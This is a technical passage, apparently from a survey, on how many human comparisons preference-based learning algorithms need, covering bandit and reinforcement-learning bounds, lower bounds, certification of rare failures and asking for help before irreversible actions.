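The threshold $\Gamma$ also has to be small enough that the learner chooses well in rounds where it doesn't query the oracle. With high probability, the estimated difference between two answers is wrong by at most $\beta u$, where $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt d$. The best answer's total in step 3 is then at least its true advantage, and the chosen answer's total is at least as high. That total overstates the chosen answer's true advantage by at most $2\beta u$. Since $u$ is at most $\Gamma$ in a round without a query, the learner loses at most $2\beta\Gamma$ in reward. If $2\beta\Gamma$ is less than $\Delta$, it loses nothing, because any wrong answer would lose at least $\Delta$.

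This requires $\Gamma$ to be about $\Delta/\sqrt d$. Substituting into $d/\Gamma^2$ gives

$$N \approx d\cdot\frac{d}{\Delta^2}=\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

One factor of $d$ comes from having $d$ weights to measure, and the other from small errors in those weights, which can add up when a pair differs in every feature. The bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so the learner needs no more comparisons for a billion prompts than for a million. Total regret is also bounded, by about $d^2/\Delta$. If $\Gamma$ were zero, APPO would request a comparison in every round, and its regret bound would grow with the square root of the number of rounds.

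With $d=10$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the formula gives $100/0.01=10{,}000$ comparisons, or $20,000 at the illustrative price of $2 each. Halving the gap to 0.05 raises this to 40,000 comparisons and $80,000. Doubling the number of features instead has the same effect.

These figures show how the count scales, but they aren't forecasts. With the explicit constants from the proof, the guarantee for the same example (with feature and weight vectors no longer than 1, and 95% confidence) requires about 190 trillion comparisons, mostly because the proof's bounds are loose. In an easy version of the problem, where the learner can test ten features one at a time, the Hoeffding calculation from the threshold example gives about 4,200 comparisons per feature, or 42,000 in total. So 10,000 is a plausible order of magnitude, but not a reliable basis for a budget.

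Some of the excess comes from lopsided comparisons. APPO's count contains the square of Wu and Sun's constant $\kappa$, which is large when one answer wins almost every time. The square is about 91 if reward differences stay within 2, and about 485 million if they can reach 10.

Two papers from September 2026 show that this factor is mostly avoidable. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the answer that currently looks best with another high-scoring answer whose margin is uncertain. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) chooses both answers together, based on the sum of their estimated rewards and the uncertainty about the difference. In both cases, $\kappa$ remains only in a part of the regret that matters less as the rounds go on. Ben Yahmed and colleagues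 conclude that comparisons are as statistically efficient as direct observations of the reward.

Both algorithms request a comparison in every round, so their results bound regret, not the number of queries. These bounds still imply a query count. For linear rewards, the average regret per round falls below $\epsilon$ after about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ rounds, which is APPO's formula with $\epsilon$ in place of the gap.

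### AURORA and the number of possible answers

AURORA, an earlier algorithm from *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023), has a simpler rule for when to call the human. It keeps every preference function that still fits the data and lists the best answer to the current prompt under each one. If the list contains only one answer, AURORA gives it without calling the human. Otherwise, it queries the human for a comparison between answers on the list.

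Its bound on the number of comparisons, up to logarithms, is

$$\frac{A^3\,b^3\,d_E^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $A$ is the number of possible answers and $b$ reflects how hard the preference function is to learn. The eluder dimension $d_E$ is the length of the longest list of comparisons in which each can still bring a surprise after the results of all those before it. For linear rewards it is about $d$.

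When a system chooses among sixteen candidate answers, the factor $A^3$ is 4,096, which turns 10,000 comparisons into 41 million. Ji and colleagues present the removal of this factor as APPO's main advance. For linear rewards the improvement is larger than they claim, because $b$ grows in proportion to $d$, so with ten features $b^3$ adds roughly another factor of 1,000. If $A$ is the number of texts a language model could write, AURORA's bound is too large to be useful.

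But AURORA needs weaker assumptions than APPO. It works with any class of preference functions that has a small eluder dimension, even when an adversary chooses the prompts. It also doesn't require the gap $\Delta$ as an input, whereas APPO needs it in advance to set its threshold. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values of $\Delta$, but that isn't very satisfying, because each trial would use human calls and finding out which one worked would take more.

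### Spending calls on the unsettled pairs

The formula $d^2/\Delta^2$ applies the difficulty of a problem's hardest decision to all of its decisions. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives a finer result for a slightly different task. The learner starts with a fixed pool of prompts, each with two answers, and must predict which answer people prefer for each prompt. As before, the features of each pair are known and the reward is linear.

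Many earlier methods query the pair with the widest confidence interval. Zhao and Jun point out that the position of the interval matters too. Suppose the learner estimates one pair's reward difference at 3, give or take 2, and another's at 0.05, give or take 0.25. The interval for the 3 is much wider, but all of it lies above zero, so the learner already knows the winner. The interval around 0.05 contains zero, so that winner is still in doubt. Their greedy algorithm scores each pair by

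$$\text{half-width of the interval}-|\text{estimated difference}|$$

and queries the pair with the highest score. In the example the scores are $-1$ and $0.2$, so the next call goes to the near-tie.

They give an example where this makes a big difference, with $d$ pairs that each depend on their own feature. All but one have a reward difference of 1, and the last has a small difference $\epsilon$. A method that uses only the width of the intervals spreads its calls almost evenly and needs about $d/\epsilon^2$ of them. The greedy method needs about $d+1/\epsilon^2$, because it drops each easy pair once it is settled. For $d=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is roughly 1,000 calls against 110, before constants. The saving depends on hard pairs being rare. If all ten pairs had a difference of 0.1, both methods would need about 1,000 calls.

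Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm, whose count depends on a quantity they call $\rho^*$:

$$\rho^*=\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{z}\;\frac{\text{squared uncertainty about pair } z \text{ under } \lambda}{(\text{true reward difference of pair } z)^2}$$

Here $\lambda$ divides the calls among the pairs. The pair with the largest ratio is the hardest to settle, and the best division makes the largest ratio as small as possible. The true differences are unknown, so the algorithm estimates them in rounds and removes pairs whose winner has become clear. The main term of its label count is $\rho^*$ times logarithmic factors. When reward differences are bounded, that term is close to a lower bound for any algorithm.

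The other terms in the count can be large. At the end, the algorithm must repeat all the queries from its main rounds with fresh answers, because its confidence formula isn't valid when earlier answers influenced the choice of pairs. It also needs a warm-up, which under the paper's formula takes at least 6.5 million labels for a problem with 100 pairs, 15 features, reward differences up to 1 and 95% confidence. Zhao and Jun used 75 warm-up labels when they tested a practical version on a synthetic problem of that size.

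That synthetic problem had 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. Zhao and Jun counted a pair as settled when its estimated difference exceeded the estimated uncertainty of that difference. Their method had settled more pairs than any of five other methods at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling, which always queries the pair closest to a tie, did worst by a wide margin. It concentrated its queries on the hard pairs, which all shared one direction in feature space, and learned little about the rest.

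Zhao and Jun tested the greedy method on Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons of chatbot answers. A small language model, Gemma 2 2B, turned each answer into a list of numbers, and they trained only a linear reward function on those numbers, using the human labels. Each method chose pairs to label in batches of 50, and they averaged the results over 50 runs. The greedy method predicted held-out human choices more accurately than the five other methods. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up, while a design that ignored the labels when choosing pairs started well and then stopped improving.

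Another test used each learned reward function to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two large reward models scored the picks. The greedy method scored higher than the five other methods at three labelling budgets, though some of the confidence intervals included zero.

This is decent evidence that the position of the interval is worth using. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, which concerns the elaborate algorithm and a person who gives a new answer to each query. In the Anthropic data, people had labelled every pair beforehand, and a "query" only revealed the recorded label.

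### If the features leave something out

All the linear results assume that the features capture everything people care about. Suppose the features are length, politeness and the number of sources, and two answers match on all three but one is false. Then $z$ is zero, so $u$ is zero, and APPO never requests that comparison. It may keep giving the false answer indefinitely.

The bound on the number of comparisons still holds because its proof uses only the sizes of the features and the threshold. APPO therefore stops querying the human within that bound whether or not it has learned the right thing. But the guarantee that rounds without a query add no regret fails, so regret can grow with every prompt, and a developer who tracked only the number of queries would not notice.

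Both Zhang and colleagues and Ben Yahmed and colleagues consider linear rewards too restrictive and, like AURORA, allow much richer classes of function. This makes the true reward less likely to lie outside the class. But their guarantees still assume that it lies inside, and a richer class generally has a larger dimension, so it needs more comparisons.

### If some answers are nearly tied

APPO also needs a positive gap that holds for every prompt. Ji and colleagues exclude exact ties when they define $\Delta$, but the bound grows without limit as the smallest remaining difference approaches zero. With ten features, a single prompt whose two best answers differ by 0.001 raises the formula from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million. Millions of real prompts will surely include some whose best answers are even closer than that.

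Sekhari and colleagues prove a version of the bound for AURORA that doesn't assume a gap. It sets a cut-off $\epsilon$ and adds a term that grows with the square of the number of prompts whose gap is below it. This bound is useful only if such prompts are very rare. If 1% of a million prompts are near-ties, the square of their number is 100 million. Even after dividing by sixteen possible answers, the result is more than a million, so the bound doesn't rule out a call in every round.

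The better solution is to accept a small loss. APPO's proof shows that a round without a comparison adds at most $2\beta\Gamma$ to the regret, whatever the gap. A developer who accepts a loss of up to $\epsilon$ per answer can therefore set the threshold from $\epsilon$, without knowing $\Delta$, and request about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons. The total regret may then grow by up to $\epsilon$ with each prompt, whereas it stayed constant in the original theorem. That seems acceptable when people find the two answers almost equally good.

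### If the human changes or contradicts themselves

The theory models the human oracle as a fixed set of weights plus independent noise. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the learner has collected 100 comparisons about politeness, so it stops requesting more of that kind. If the company later rewrites its labelling instructions, or the next panel of reviewers prefers bluntness, $u$ stays low because it depends only on which pairs the learner has queried. APPO would keep using the old weight. To detect the change, it would have to discard old comparisons or keep making some queries that the theory counts as unnecessary.

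A consistent bias is harder to detect. If reviewers always prefer confident answers, a linear reward still fits their choices, and the learner accurately estimates weights that include the bias. The guarantee then holds for the reviewers' reward, but not necessarily for the one the developer intended.

The Bradley–Terry model can't represent preferences that run in a cycle, and such preferences break AURORA's assumptions too. "Best" then needs another definition, and Zhang and colleagues list several from the earlier literature. A Condorcet winner beats every other option head to head, but may not exist when preferences run in a cycle. A Borda winner, the option with the highest average chance of winning, always exists. The same literature includes algorithms that tolerate some corrupted answers. Each of these changes requires a new proof, and $d^2/\Delta^2$ doesn't automatically carry over.

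### Whether $d$ means anything for a language model

In the Anthropic test, the frozen language model turns each answer into a fixed list of numbers, and $d$ is the length of that list. Such lists often contain thousands of numbers. With $d=2{,}000$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the formula gives 400 million comparisons, which would cost $800 million at $2 each.

Real training has worked with far fewer comparisons. Sekhari and colleagues put the human feedback behind InstructGPT at around 30,000 pieces, which by the theorem would be enough for only about 17 features at a gap of 0.1. Leike's higher figure of 50,000 would be enough for about 22. This suggests that the total number of features is the wrong number to use. If answers differ mainly in twenty or so directions, the remaining directions add very little to the sum that limits the number of comparisons, and the learner needs about as many as if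 $d$ were twenty. These figures are consistent with the theorem, which only says how many comparisons are sufficient, and InstructGPT had an easier goal than giving the best answer to every prompt.

Theorists call this kind of count an effective dimension. Ben Yahmed and colleagues describe earlier work on neural networks in which regret is proportional to an effective dimension, but that work applies to extremely wide networks, whose features hardly change during training. Sekhari and colleagues name only linear functions and closely related classes as having a small eluder dimension.

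Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the features, so $\Sigma$ computed from old comparisons no longer measures uncertainty correctly. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't apply to ADPO, their version of APPO for language models. A developer could estimate an effective dimension for a frozen model from its own preference data and use it to compare tasks. While a model is still learning its features, however, $d$ is at best a rough label for the number of different things it has to learn from people's judgements.

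## Theory: how many comparisons a multi-step task needs

In many tasks, each step changes the situation the system faces next. Theorists describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a horizon $H$ (the number of steps) and dynamics (the chance that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state). A person now compares two trajectories, or complete runs of the task, and under the Bradley–Terry model the answer depends on the difference between their total rewards.

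The learner has to find out both the reward and the dynamics. Only people can tell it about the reward, but it can learn the dynamics without them by trying actions and recording what happens, which may take a huge number of trials. The two problems are connected because the learner can only show people trajectories that it knows how to produce, whereas in the single-step setting it could ask about any pair of answers.

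Suppose a warehouse robot has a map with 100 positions and four possible moves in each. A journey lasts ten steps, and its total reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on $d=10$ features, such as the distance kept from people. The robot needs a policy whose average reward is within $\epsilon=0.1$ of the best possible. Wu and Sun's constant $\kappa$ is then about 5.1, and its square about 26. The counts below omit constants and logarithms, and most also omit powers of the horizon, so they are useful for comparing methods but not for budgeting.

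### Exploring first and asking afterwards

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two problems completely. Their algorithm, REGIME, works as follows:

1. The learner explores without any reward until it has a model of the dynamics that is accurate on average under every policy.
2. Using this model, it finds the two policies whose average features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered. The measure is the same $u$ that APPO uses in the single-step case. It repeats this $N$ times.
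3. It runs each pair of policies in the real environment and records the two trajectories.
4. People compare the $N$ pairs of trajectories.
5. The learner fits the reward weights to the answers and computes the best policy under its model.

People take part only in step 4. Since $u$ doesn't depend on their answers, the learner can prepare the whole list of pairs before anyone sees the first one. Many people can then compare pairs in parallel, and engineers can adjust the later training without collecting more answers. The exploration is "reward-agnostic", so the same trajectories can be reused for a different task, as long as its reward depends on the same features.

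The number of human labels is about

$$N_{\text{human}}\approx\frac{\kappa^2d^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

The number of states and the number of actions don't appear in the formula for REGIME's label count. Zhan and colleagues compare REGIME with an earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues, which requests a label for every pair of trajectories while it is still learning the dynamics. That algorithm needs about $(|S|^2|A|d+\kappa^2d^2)/\epsilon^2$ labels, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. For the robot, this is 40 million labels, compared with 259,000 for REGIME. At the illustrative $2 per label, the earlier algorithm's labels would cost $80 million and REGIME's about $520,000. If the map grew to 200 positions, the earlier algorithm would need 160 million labels, while REGIME would still need 259,000.

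REGIME still needs about 40 million pairs of trajectories, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a physical robot. Having more people label the trajectories wouldn't reduce that number. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) splits the learner's loss into parts, and the part due to unknown dynamics stays the same however many sources there are, because they all label the same trajectories.

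The horizon and $\kappa$ can both make the label count very large. The horizon appears to the fifth power in the full theorem, which gives a factor of 100,000 for a ten-step journey. If the robot could earn up to 1 at every step, the total rewards of two journeys could differ by 10, and the larger $\kappa$ would raise $\kappa^2d^2/\epsilon^2$ from 259,000 to about 5 trillion.

Zhan and colleagues avoid this growth by having people compare two actions in the same state. An action's score is the total reward the robot would get by taking it and then behaving optimally. One wrong action usually reduces that total only slightly when the robot can recover from it, so the differences between scores stay small. If no single action can reduce the total by more than 1, $\kappa$ is back at 5.1 even for long journeys. But the comparison is harder for the person. Judging which of two chess moves is better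 under perfect play takes a very strong player, even though anyone can see who won a finished game.

A more basic problem with REGIME is that nobody knows how to run step 2 efficiently. Wu and Sun point out that ordinary planning methods don't apply. Those methods work backwards from the last step of the task, which relies on total reward being a sum over steps, and the measure in step 2 isn't such a sum. Trying every policy is infeasible, because even if the robot always makes the same move in the same position, it has $4^{100}$ possible policies, a number with 61 digits.

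### Comparing every uncertain trajectory with one reference

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows how to reuse ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, which work with visible rewards, when a human gives comparisons instead. An interface between the algorithm and the human turns the comparisons into approximate rewards.

The interface starts by running a random policy once and keeping the result as a reference trajectory. It also keeps a set of all the reward functions that are still plausible. When the learning algorithm requests the reward of a new trajectory, the interface checks how much the difference in reward between the new trajectory and the reference varies across these functions. If the difference barely varies, the interface returns it without asking a human. Otherwise, people compare the two trajectories $m$ times, and the interface converts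 the new trajectory's share of the votes into a reward difference by inverting the Bradley–Terry formula, so 75% of the votes becomes 1.1. It then discards the reward functions that fit the results badly.

Each trajectory needs many repeats. Near a tie, an error of 0.1 in the reward changes the share of votes by only 2.5 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality therefore requires about 2,950 repeats to reach that accuracy on one trajectory with 95% confidence. The proof requires roughly $d$ times that number because the errors on different trajectories add up.

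The eluder dimension, which also appears in AURORA's bound, limits the number of trajectories that need this treatment. It is the length of the longest list of trajectories in which, for each trajectory, two possible reward functions nearly agree on everything earlier in the list but clearly disagree on that trajectory. If the reward is a weighted sum of ten features, the dimension is about ten, because the rewards of ten suitably varied trajectories determine the weights. If the reward is instead a table with a separate entry for each of the robot's 400 combinations of position and move, the dimension is about 400, because no entry gives any information about another.

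The eluder dimension describes the worst case. In the threshold example, halving found the right position among 1,024 in ten questions. But someone who checked the positions in order could be in doubt at nearly every one, so the eluder dimension is about 1,023. A bound based on it can be far too pessimistic for a learner that chooses its own questions. Such a bound suits the interface better, because there the learning algorithm decides which trajectory comes next. Assuming a finite eluder dimension remains standard, and the analysis in *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for learning from recorded trajectories, still requires one for differences in total reward.

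Multiplying the number of doubtful trajectories by the repeats gives

$$\frac{\kappa^2d_E^2}{g(\epsilon)^2}$$

where $d_E$ is the eluder dimension and $g(\epsilon)$ is the error in the rewards that the learning algorithm can tolerate. The number of trials is the same as with visible rewards. Wang and colleagues say that the number of queries depends only on how hard the reward is to learn, but this isn't quite right, because $g(\epsilon)$ depends on the learning algorithm. GOLF, one of the algorithms they plug in, tolerates less error in more complex environments, and their query bound for it grows accordingly.

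For a small environment like the robot's, $g(\epsilon)$ is about $\epsilon/H$. If people compare the immediate rewards of single moves, the formula gives 26 million queries with ten features and 41 billion with a 400-entry table. The learning algorithm needs about 40 million journeys, so with a table the guarantee allows roughly a thousand queries per journey and offers little saving.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the method requires people to be inconsistent in a known way. If people always pick the better trajectory, the best policy can be impossible to identify. Suppose they always prefer outcome A to B and B to C. One policy leads to B for certain, and another leads to A or C with equal chance. Which policy is better depends on whether the gap in value between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C, and perfectly consistent answers give no information about the size of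 either gap. With Bradley–Terry noise, the gaps can be estimated from how often people prefer one outcome to another.

This makes the repeats a weak point, because they have to be independent, so thousands of them would take thousands of people. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to a variant in which a person ranks many copies of the same two trajectories at once, but it also applies to the basic method.

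The same paper also gives an algorithm without the repeats, P-OMLE, which requests one comparison with the reference in every round. For trajectory comparisons, its bound grows with $d_E$, while the interface's grows with $d_E^3$, but P-OMLE's bound has an added factor for the size of the reward class. Because P-OMLE queries while it is still learning the dynamics, the number of human comparisons again depends on the complexity of the dynamics.

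If preferences form a cycle, no reward function fits them. In that case, Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that wins at least half the time against any other. In rock-paper-scissors, that means playing each option with probability one third. Such a policy always exists. When preferences depend only on the final state, their method for finding it uses one comparison per round, so it doesn't reduce the number of calls to the human.

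### Trading regret against queries

Both methods so far aim to end with a good policy. Wu and Sun also want low regret and an algorithm that runs in reasonable time, so they explore by adding random noise.

In each round, the algorithm fits reward weights to the comparisons so far, then adds noise to those weights, with more noise in directions that few comparisons have covered. It adds noise to its estimates of long-term value in the same way. It can then use ordinary planning to compute the best policy for these noisy estimates. Sometimes the noise makes an unfamiliar route look attractive, and the robot tries it.

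The algorithm compares a trajectory from the new policy with one from the previous round's policy. Wu and Sun recommend this over the usual practice of taking both trajectories from the same policy, because two runs of a nearly settled policy are so alike that there is little to compare.

Over $T$ rounds, the regret grows like $T^{1-\beta}$ and the number of queries like $T^{2\beta}$, where $\beta$ lies between 0 and ½ and depends on how much the randomly drawn reward models must disagree before the algorithm queries the human. For a million rounds, and leaving out every other factor, the choices look like this:

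| $\beta$ | Queries | Total regret | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| ¼ | 1,000 | about 32,000 | 0.032 |
| ½ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

In each row the number of queries is one divided by the square of the average regret, which is the $1/\epsilon^2$ rule again. APPO's query count stopped growing in the single-step case because its bound relies on a positive gap. Wu and Sun do not assume a gap, and without that assumption no algorithm can achieve a better tradeoff in $T$ on every problem.

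The other factors are large. With weights of length at most 1, Wu and Sun's formula gives about 370 million queries for the robot to reach an average loss of 0.1, compared with 259,000 for REGIME. One term in the regret bound contains $d^{17/2}$, which is over 300 million for ten features. That is far more than the robot could lose in a million journeys, so the bound guarantees nothing useful until the number of rounds is much larger. Wu and Sun accept that these factors may be loose. The result is still important because it proves that an algorithm can combine low regret, few queries and reasonable computing time.

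It applies when the reward and the dynamics are linear in known features. For richer classes they propose a second algorithm, which draws a complete guess at the dynamics and reward from a probability distribution, then acts on that guess. Computing that distribution exactly is usually infeasible, but practitioners can approximate it by training several models on resampled data.

### When more accuracy needs no more labels

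All these counts grow as $1/\epsilon^2$, so cutting the permitted error from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the human bill by 100. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, have a bound in which $\epsilon$ doesn't appear:

$$\frac{H\dim^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\dim$ is the larger of the eluder dimension and a related measure of the size of the class, and is about $d$ in the linear case. The query is also different, since a person judges whether a single action in a single state is good or bad.

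Like REGIME, the algorithm first explores without a reward. It then repeatedly picks the recorded action on which the plausible models of the human differ most, and sends all the selected actions to people in one batch. It does this separately for each of the $H$ steps.

The bound does not depend on $\epsilon$ because Kong and Yang assume that every action is worth exactly 1 or 0, and that the chance a person calls it good always differs from 50% by more than $\Delta$. After about $\dim^2/\Delta^2$ labels per step, the estimated chance falls on the correct side of 50% for every recorded action, so the learned rewards are exactly right. Any further accuracy comes from learning the dynamics better, which requires more trials but no more labels.

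If people are right at least 80% of the time, $\Delta$ is 0.3, and the robot needs about 11,000 labels whether the permitted error is 0.1 or 0.01. Kong and Yang think a constant $\Delta$ is reasonable, since people who answer almost at random can't teach the robot anything. But the assumption has to hold for every action in every state. If reviewers call it good to pass a colleague at two metres and bad at ten centimetres, there is probably a distance in between where they split evenly, and the theorem doesn't apply if there is even one such case.

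In an appendix they allow some borderline cases, as long as these become rare quickly enough near 50%. The bound then depends on the number of states and on $\epsilon$ again, and the dependence on $\epsilon$ is worse than before. Even when the share of cases within a given distance of 50% shrinks in proportion to that distance, the bound grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving the error multiplies it by 16.

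Not knowing $\Delta$ is a smaller problem. The algorithm can guess ½, then ¼, and so on, each time checking whether the fitted model's probabilities stay away from 50%. Each halving quadruples the number of labels, so the failed guesses together use about a third as many labels as the successful one.

Kong and Yang also ran a small simulation with a program as the teacher. To get within 0.02 of the best policy, their method used about 70 queries, while random selection used about 200. Getting within 0.01 took about 150 queries and 2,000 steps in the environment. The number of queries grew with accuracy here. This is compatible with the theorem, which only gives an upper bound, and both runs were far below it.

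### Batches that people can answer in parallel

When an algorithm requests one comparison per round, the person and the machine repeatedly wait for each other. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) addresses this problem while keeping the computation manageable.

Their basic algorithm adds noise to the reward weights, as Wu and Sun's does, but hands the noisy reward to any standard reinforcement learning method. The dynamics no longer have to be linear. The version that aims only for a good final policy needs about $\kappa d^3/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, or 509,000 for the robot. That is twice REGIME's number. But the formula contains $\kappa$ where REGIME's contains $\kappa^2$, so it gives the lower count whenever $\kappa$ exceeds $d$, as it will in most long tasks. (Schlaginhaufen and colleagues themselves compare their count with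 REGIME's total number of trials, which makes their advantage look larger than it is.)

The improved version collects pairs of trajectories without asking about any of them until, together, they would add enough information, as measured by the determinant of the matrix $\Sigma$ from the single-step theory. A larger determinant means that the region of plausible reward weights has a smaller volume. Once the determinant has grown by a fixed factor, the algorithm selects pairs one at a time, always taking the pair that increases the determinant most, which is a form of D-optimal experimental design. It stops when the selected pairs are as informative as the whole collection, and people then label the selected pairs in parallel.

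The number of batches grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. If there are ten features, trajectory features and discounting are scaled so that totals stay within 1, and a new batch starts each time the determinant doubles, then a million rounds produce at most about 166 batches. A labelling team could handle that many batches, but not a million separate requests.

Batching reduces waiting time, but the theory doesn't guarantee fewer labels, because in the worst case no pair is redundant and the algorithm sends them all. On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with preferences computed from the task's own reward, the version with selection used far fewer queries than the basic one and reached the highest reward.

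The table omits logarithms from every query bound and powers of the horizon from every bound except Kong and Yang's. For Wu and Sun, $\epsilon$ is the average regret per round over a long run, and $B$ is the largest possible length of the weight vector.

| Method | Main assumptions | What a person judges | Query bound | Can a computer run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, REGIME | Linear reward; dynamics learnable without a reward | Two whole trajectories, all in one batch | $\kappa^2d^2/\epsilon^2$ | No known efficient way, even in small environments |
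| Wang and colleagues, interface | Known noise model; small eluder dimension; learning algorithm tolerates reward errors up to $g(\epsilon)$ | A trajectory or single move against a fixed reference, many times | $\kappa^2d_E^2/g(\epsilon)^2$ | Yes in small environments; otherwise depends on the learning algorithm |
| Wu and Sun, linear version | Linear reward and linear dynamics | Trajectories from the current and previous policies, if reward models disagree | $d^5(\kappa+B^2)^2/\epsilon^2$ | Yes |
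| Kong and Yang | Rewards of 0 or 1; answers always more than $\Delta$ from 50–50 | Whether one action is good or bad | $H\dim^2/\Delta^2$ | Yes in a small simulation; harder for rich reward classes |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Linear reward; a standard method that nearly solves the task for any given reward | Two whole trajectories, in batches in the improved version | $\kappa d^3/\epsilon^2$ | Yes, if the standard method is efficient |

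## Theory: lower bounds, rare failures and irreversible mistakes

A lower bound is a number of calls that every algorithm needs, whereas each upper bound in the last table is a number that is enough for one particular algorithm. The simplest lower bound comes from counting. In the threshold example, nine yes-or-no answers could distinguish at most $2^9$ cases. In general, an algorithm needs at least $\log_2 K$ yes-or-no answers to tell $K$ reward functions apart.

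If a reward function has $d$ weights, and each weight has $1/\epsilon$ levels worth telling apart, then $K=(1/\epsilon)^d$. For $d=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$,

$$\log_2 K = 100\times\log_2 100\approx 664$$

At $2 per call, 664 answers would cost about $1,300. But a perfect answer carries one bit of information, and an answer that is right 75% of the time carries only

$$1+0.75\log_2 0.75+0.25\log_2 0.25\approx 0.189\text{ bits}$$

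which raises the minimum to about 3,500 answers. If people are right 55% of the time, each answer carries 0.0072 bits, and the minimum is about 92,000.

### Why comparisons usually need far more

The counting bound describes the best case, in which each question splits the remaining candidates in half and every answer is equally reliable. Comparisons become less reliable as the candidates get closer together. If only two reward functions remain, one in which A beats B by 0.01 and one in which B beats A by 0.01, the counting bound is one answer. But under the Bradley–Terry model, people pick the better option only 50.25% of the time, so a majority vote needs about 108,000 answers to be right with 95% confidence.

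Estimating a weight has the same problem. After $n$ comparisons of outputs that differ by 1 in a single feature, the standard error of that feature's weight is at best $2/\sqrt n$. Reducing it to 0.01 takes at least 40,000 comparisons, or 4 million for 100 weights measured one at a time. That is over a thousand times the counting bound of 3,500. Because the error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, the upper bounds in the two preceding sections mostly grow as $1/\epsilon^2$. The counting bound is still correct, but learning from ordinary comparisons usually takes far more of them.

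Prior knowledge reduces the number of answers needed. If pre-training has already ruled out all but a thousand candidates, ten perfect answers could be enough. More generally, the number of bits still needed is about $\log_2(1/w)$, where $w$ is the probability that the model already assigns to the true function. The reduction is much smaller when the task requires precise weights. An initial estimate of a weight with a standard error of 0.1 is equivalent to 400 comparisons, which is 1% of the 40,000. Pre-training can therefore replace most of the human calls only if rough accuracy is acceptable. If the model has ruled out the true function, more answers will only lead it to the best of the wrong ones.

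### Certifying that failures are rare

People also have to check that a trained system doesn't occasionally do something terrible. Suppose reviewers examine $n$ randomly chosen outputs and find no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

which falls to 5% when $pn=\ln 20\approx 3$. A clean record therefore rules out failure rates above about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Certifying a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks, which cost $60,000 at $2 each or $3 million at $100 each.

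Even at that limit, a service that gives ten million answers a day could fail a thousand times a day. A limit of one in a million would take 3 million checks. A single failure among the checks raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the original target would need about 47,000 checks. If reviewers overlook half of the failures, they need twice as many checks. The random sample also has to resemble the prompts the system will actually get.

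Pre-training may well make failures rarer, but it doesn't reduce the number of checks needed to show that they are rare, because the $3/n$ rule doesn't depend on how the system was trained. A developer could count 20,000 clean checks of an earlier version towards the total, but only by assuming that the new version fails no more often than the old one.

Targeted search finds failures much sooner than random checking. Suppose one output in 10,000 is a failure, and 90% of the failures come from the 1% of prompts that ask about drug doses. Random checking takes 10,000 checks on average to find the first failure. Among the dose prompts, the failure rate is 0.9%, so a reviewer who looks only there finds one after about 111 checks on average.

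Targeting dose prompts helps much less with certification. After the developer fixes the problem, 300 checks of dose prompts with no failures would bound the failure rate there at 1%, so these prompts could add at most one failure per 10,000 outputs overall. But those checks give no information about the other 99% of prompts. Bounding their contribution at one failure per 10,000 outputs still takes nearly 30,000 random checks. The developer can skip these checks only with some other reason to trust the system on those prompts, for instance if it refuses every prompt outside a short approved list.

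Nayebi (2026) recommends this kind of targeting in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*. The paper argues that a limited sample from a large task space will systematically miss rare, very harmful cases, so oversight should concentrate on the parts that matter most for safety. This is good advice for finding failures, but it requires knowing which parts are dangerous.

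### Asking before an irreversible action

Checking outputs afterwards doesn't help if the first failure does permanent damage. The regret bounds have the same weakness, because most of those algorithms learn by trying things and making up for the losses later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent with no other information can't tell which is which without trying one. Some earlier guarantees avoid the problem only by defining regret relative to the best policy from the agent's current state. Under that definition, an agent already in Hell, where every action is equally bad, incurs no further regret.

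A person who knows the answer solves the problem with one query. They answer it by showing what they would do in the current situation, rather than by making a comparison.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an agent that imitates such a person in a world that never resets. At each step it does the following:

1. It updates a probability for every policy the person might be following, based on the actions the person has chosen so far.
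2. It keeps the most probable policies. A constant $\alpha$ sets how improbable a policy must be before the agent ignores it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, and takes the action with that probability.
4. With whatever probability is left over, it calls the person, who then chooses.

If one policy gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the agent takes the first action 60% of the time, takes the second 30% of the time, and asks the person the remaining 10%. If any policy it considers plausible would never choose an action, the agent never takes that action on its own.

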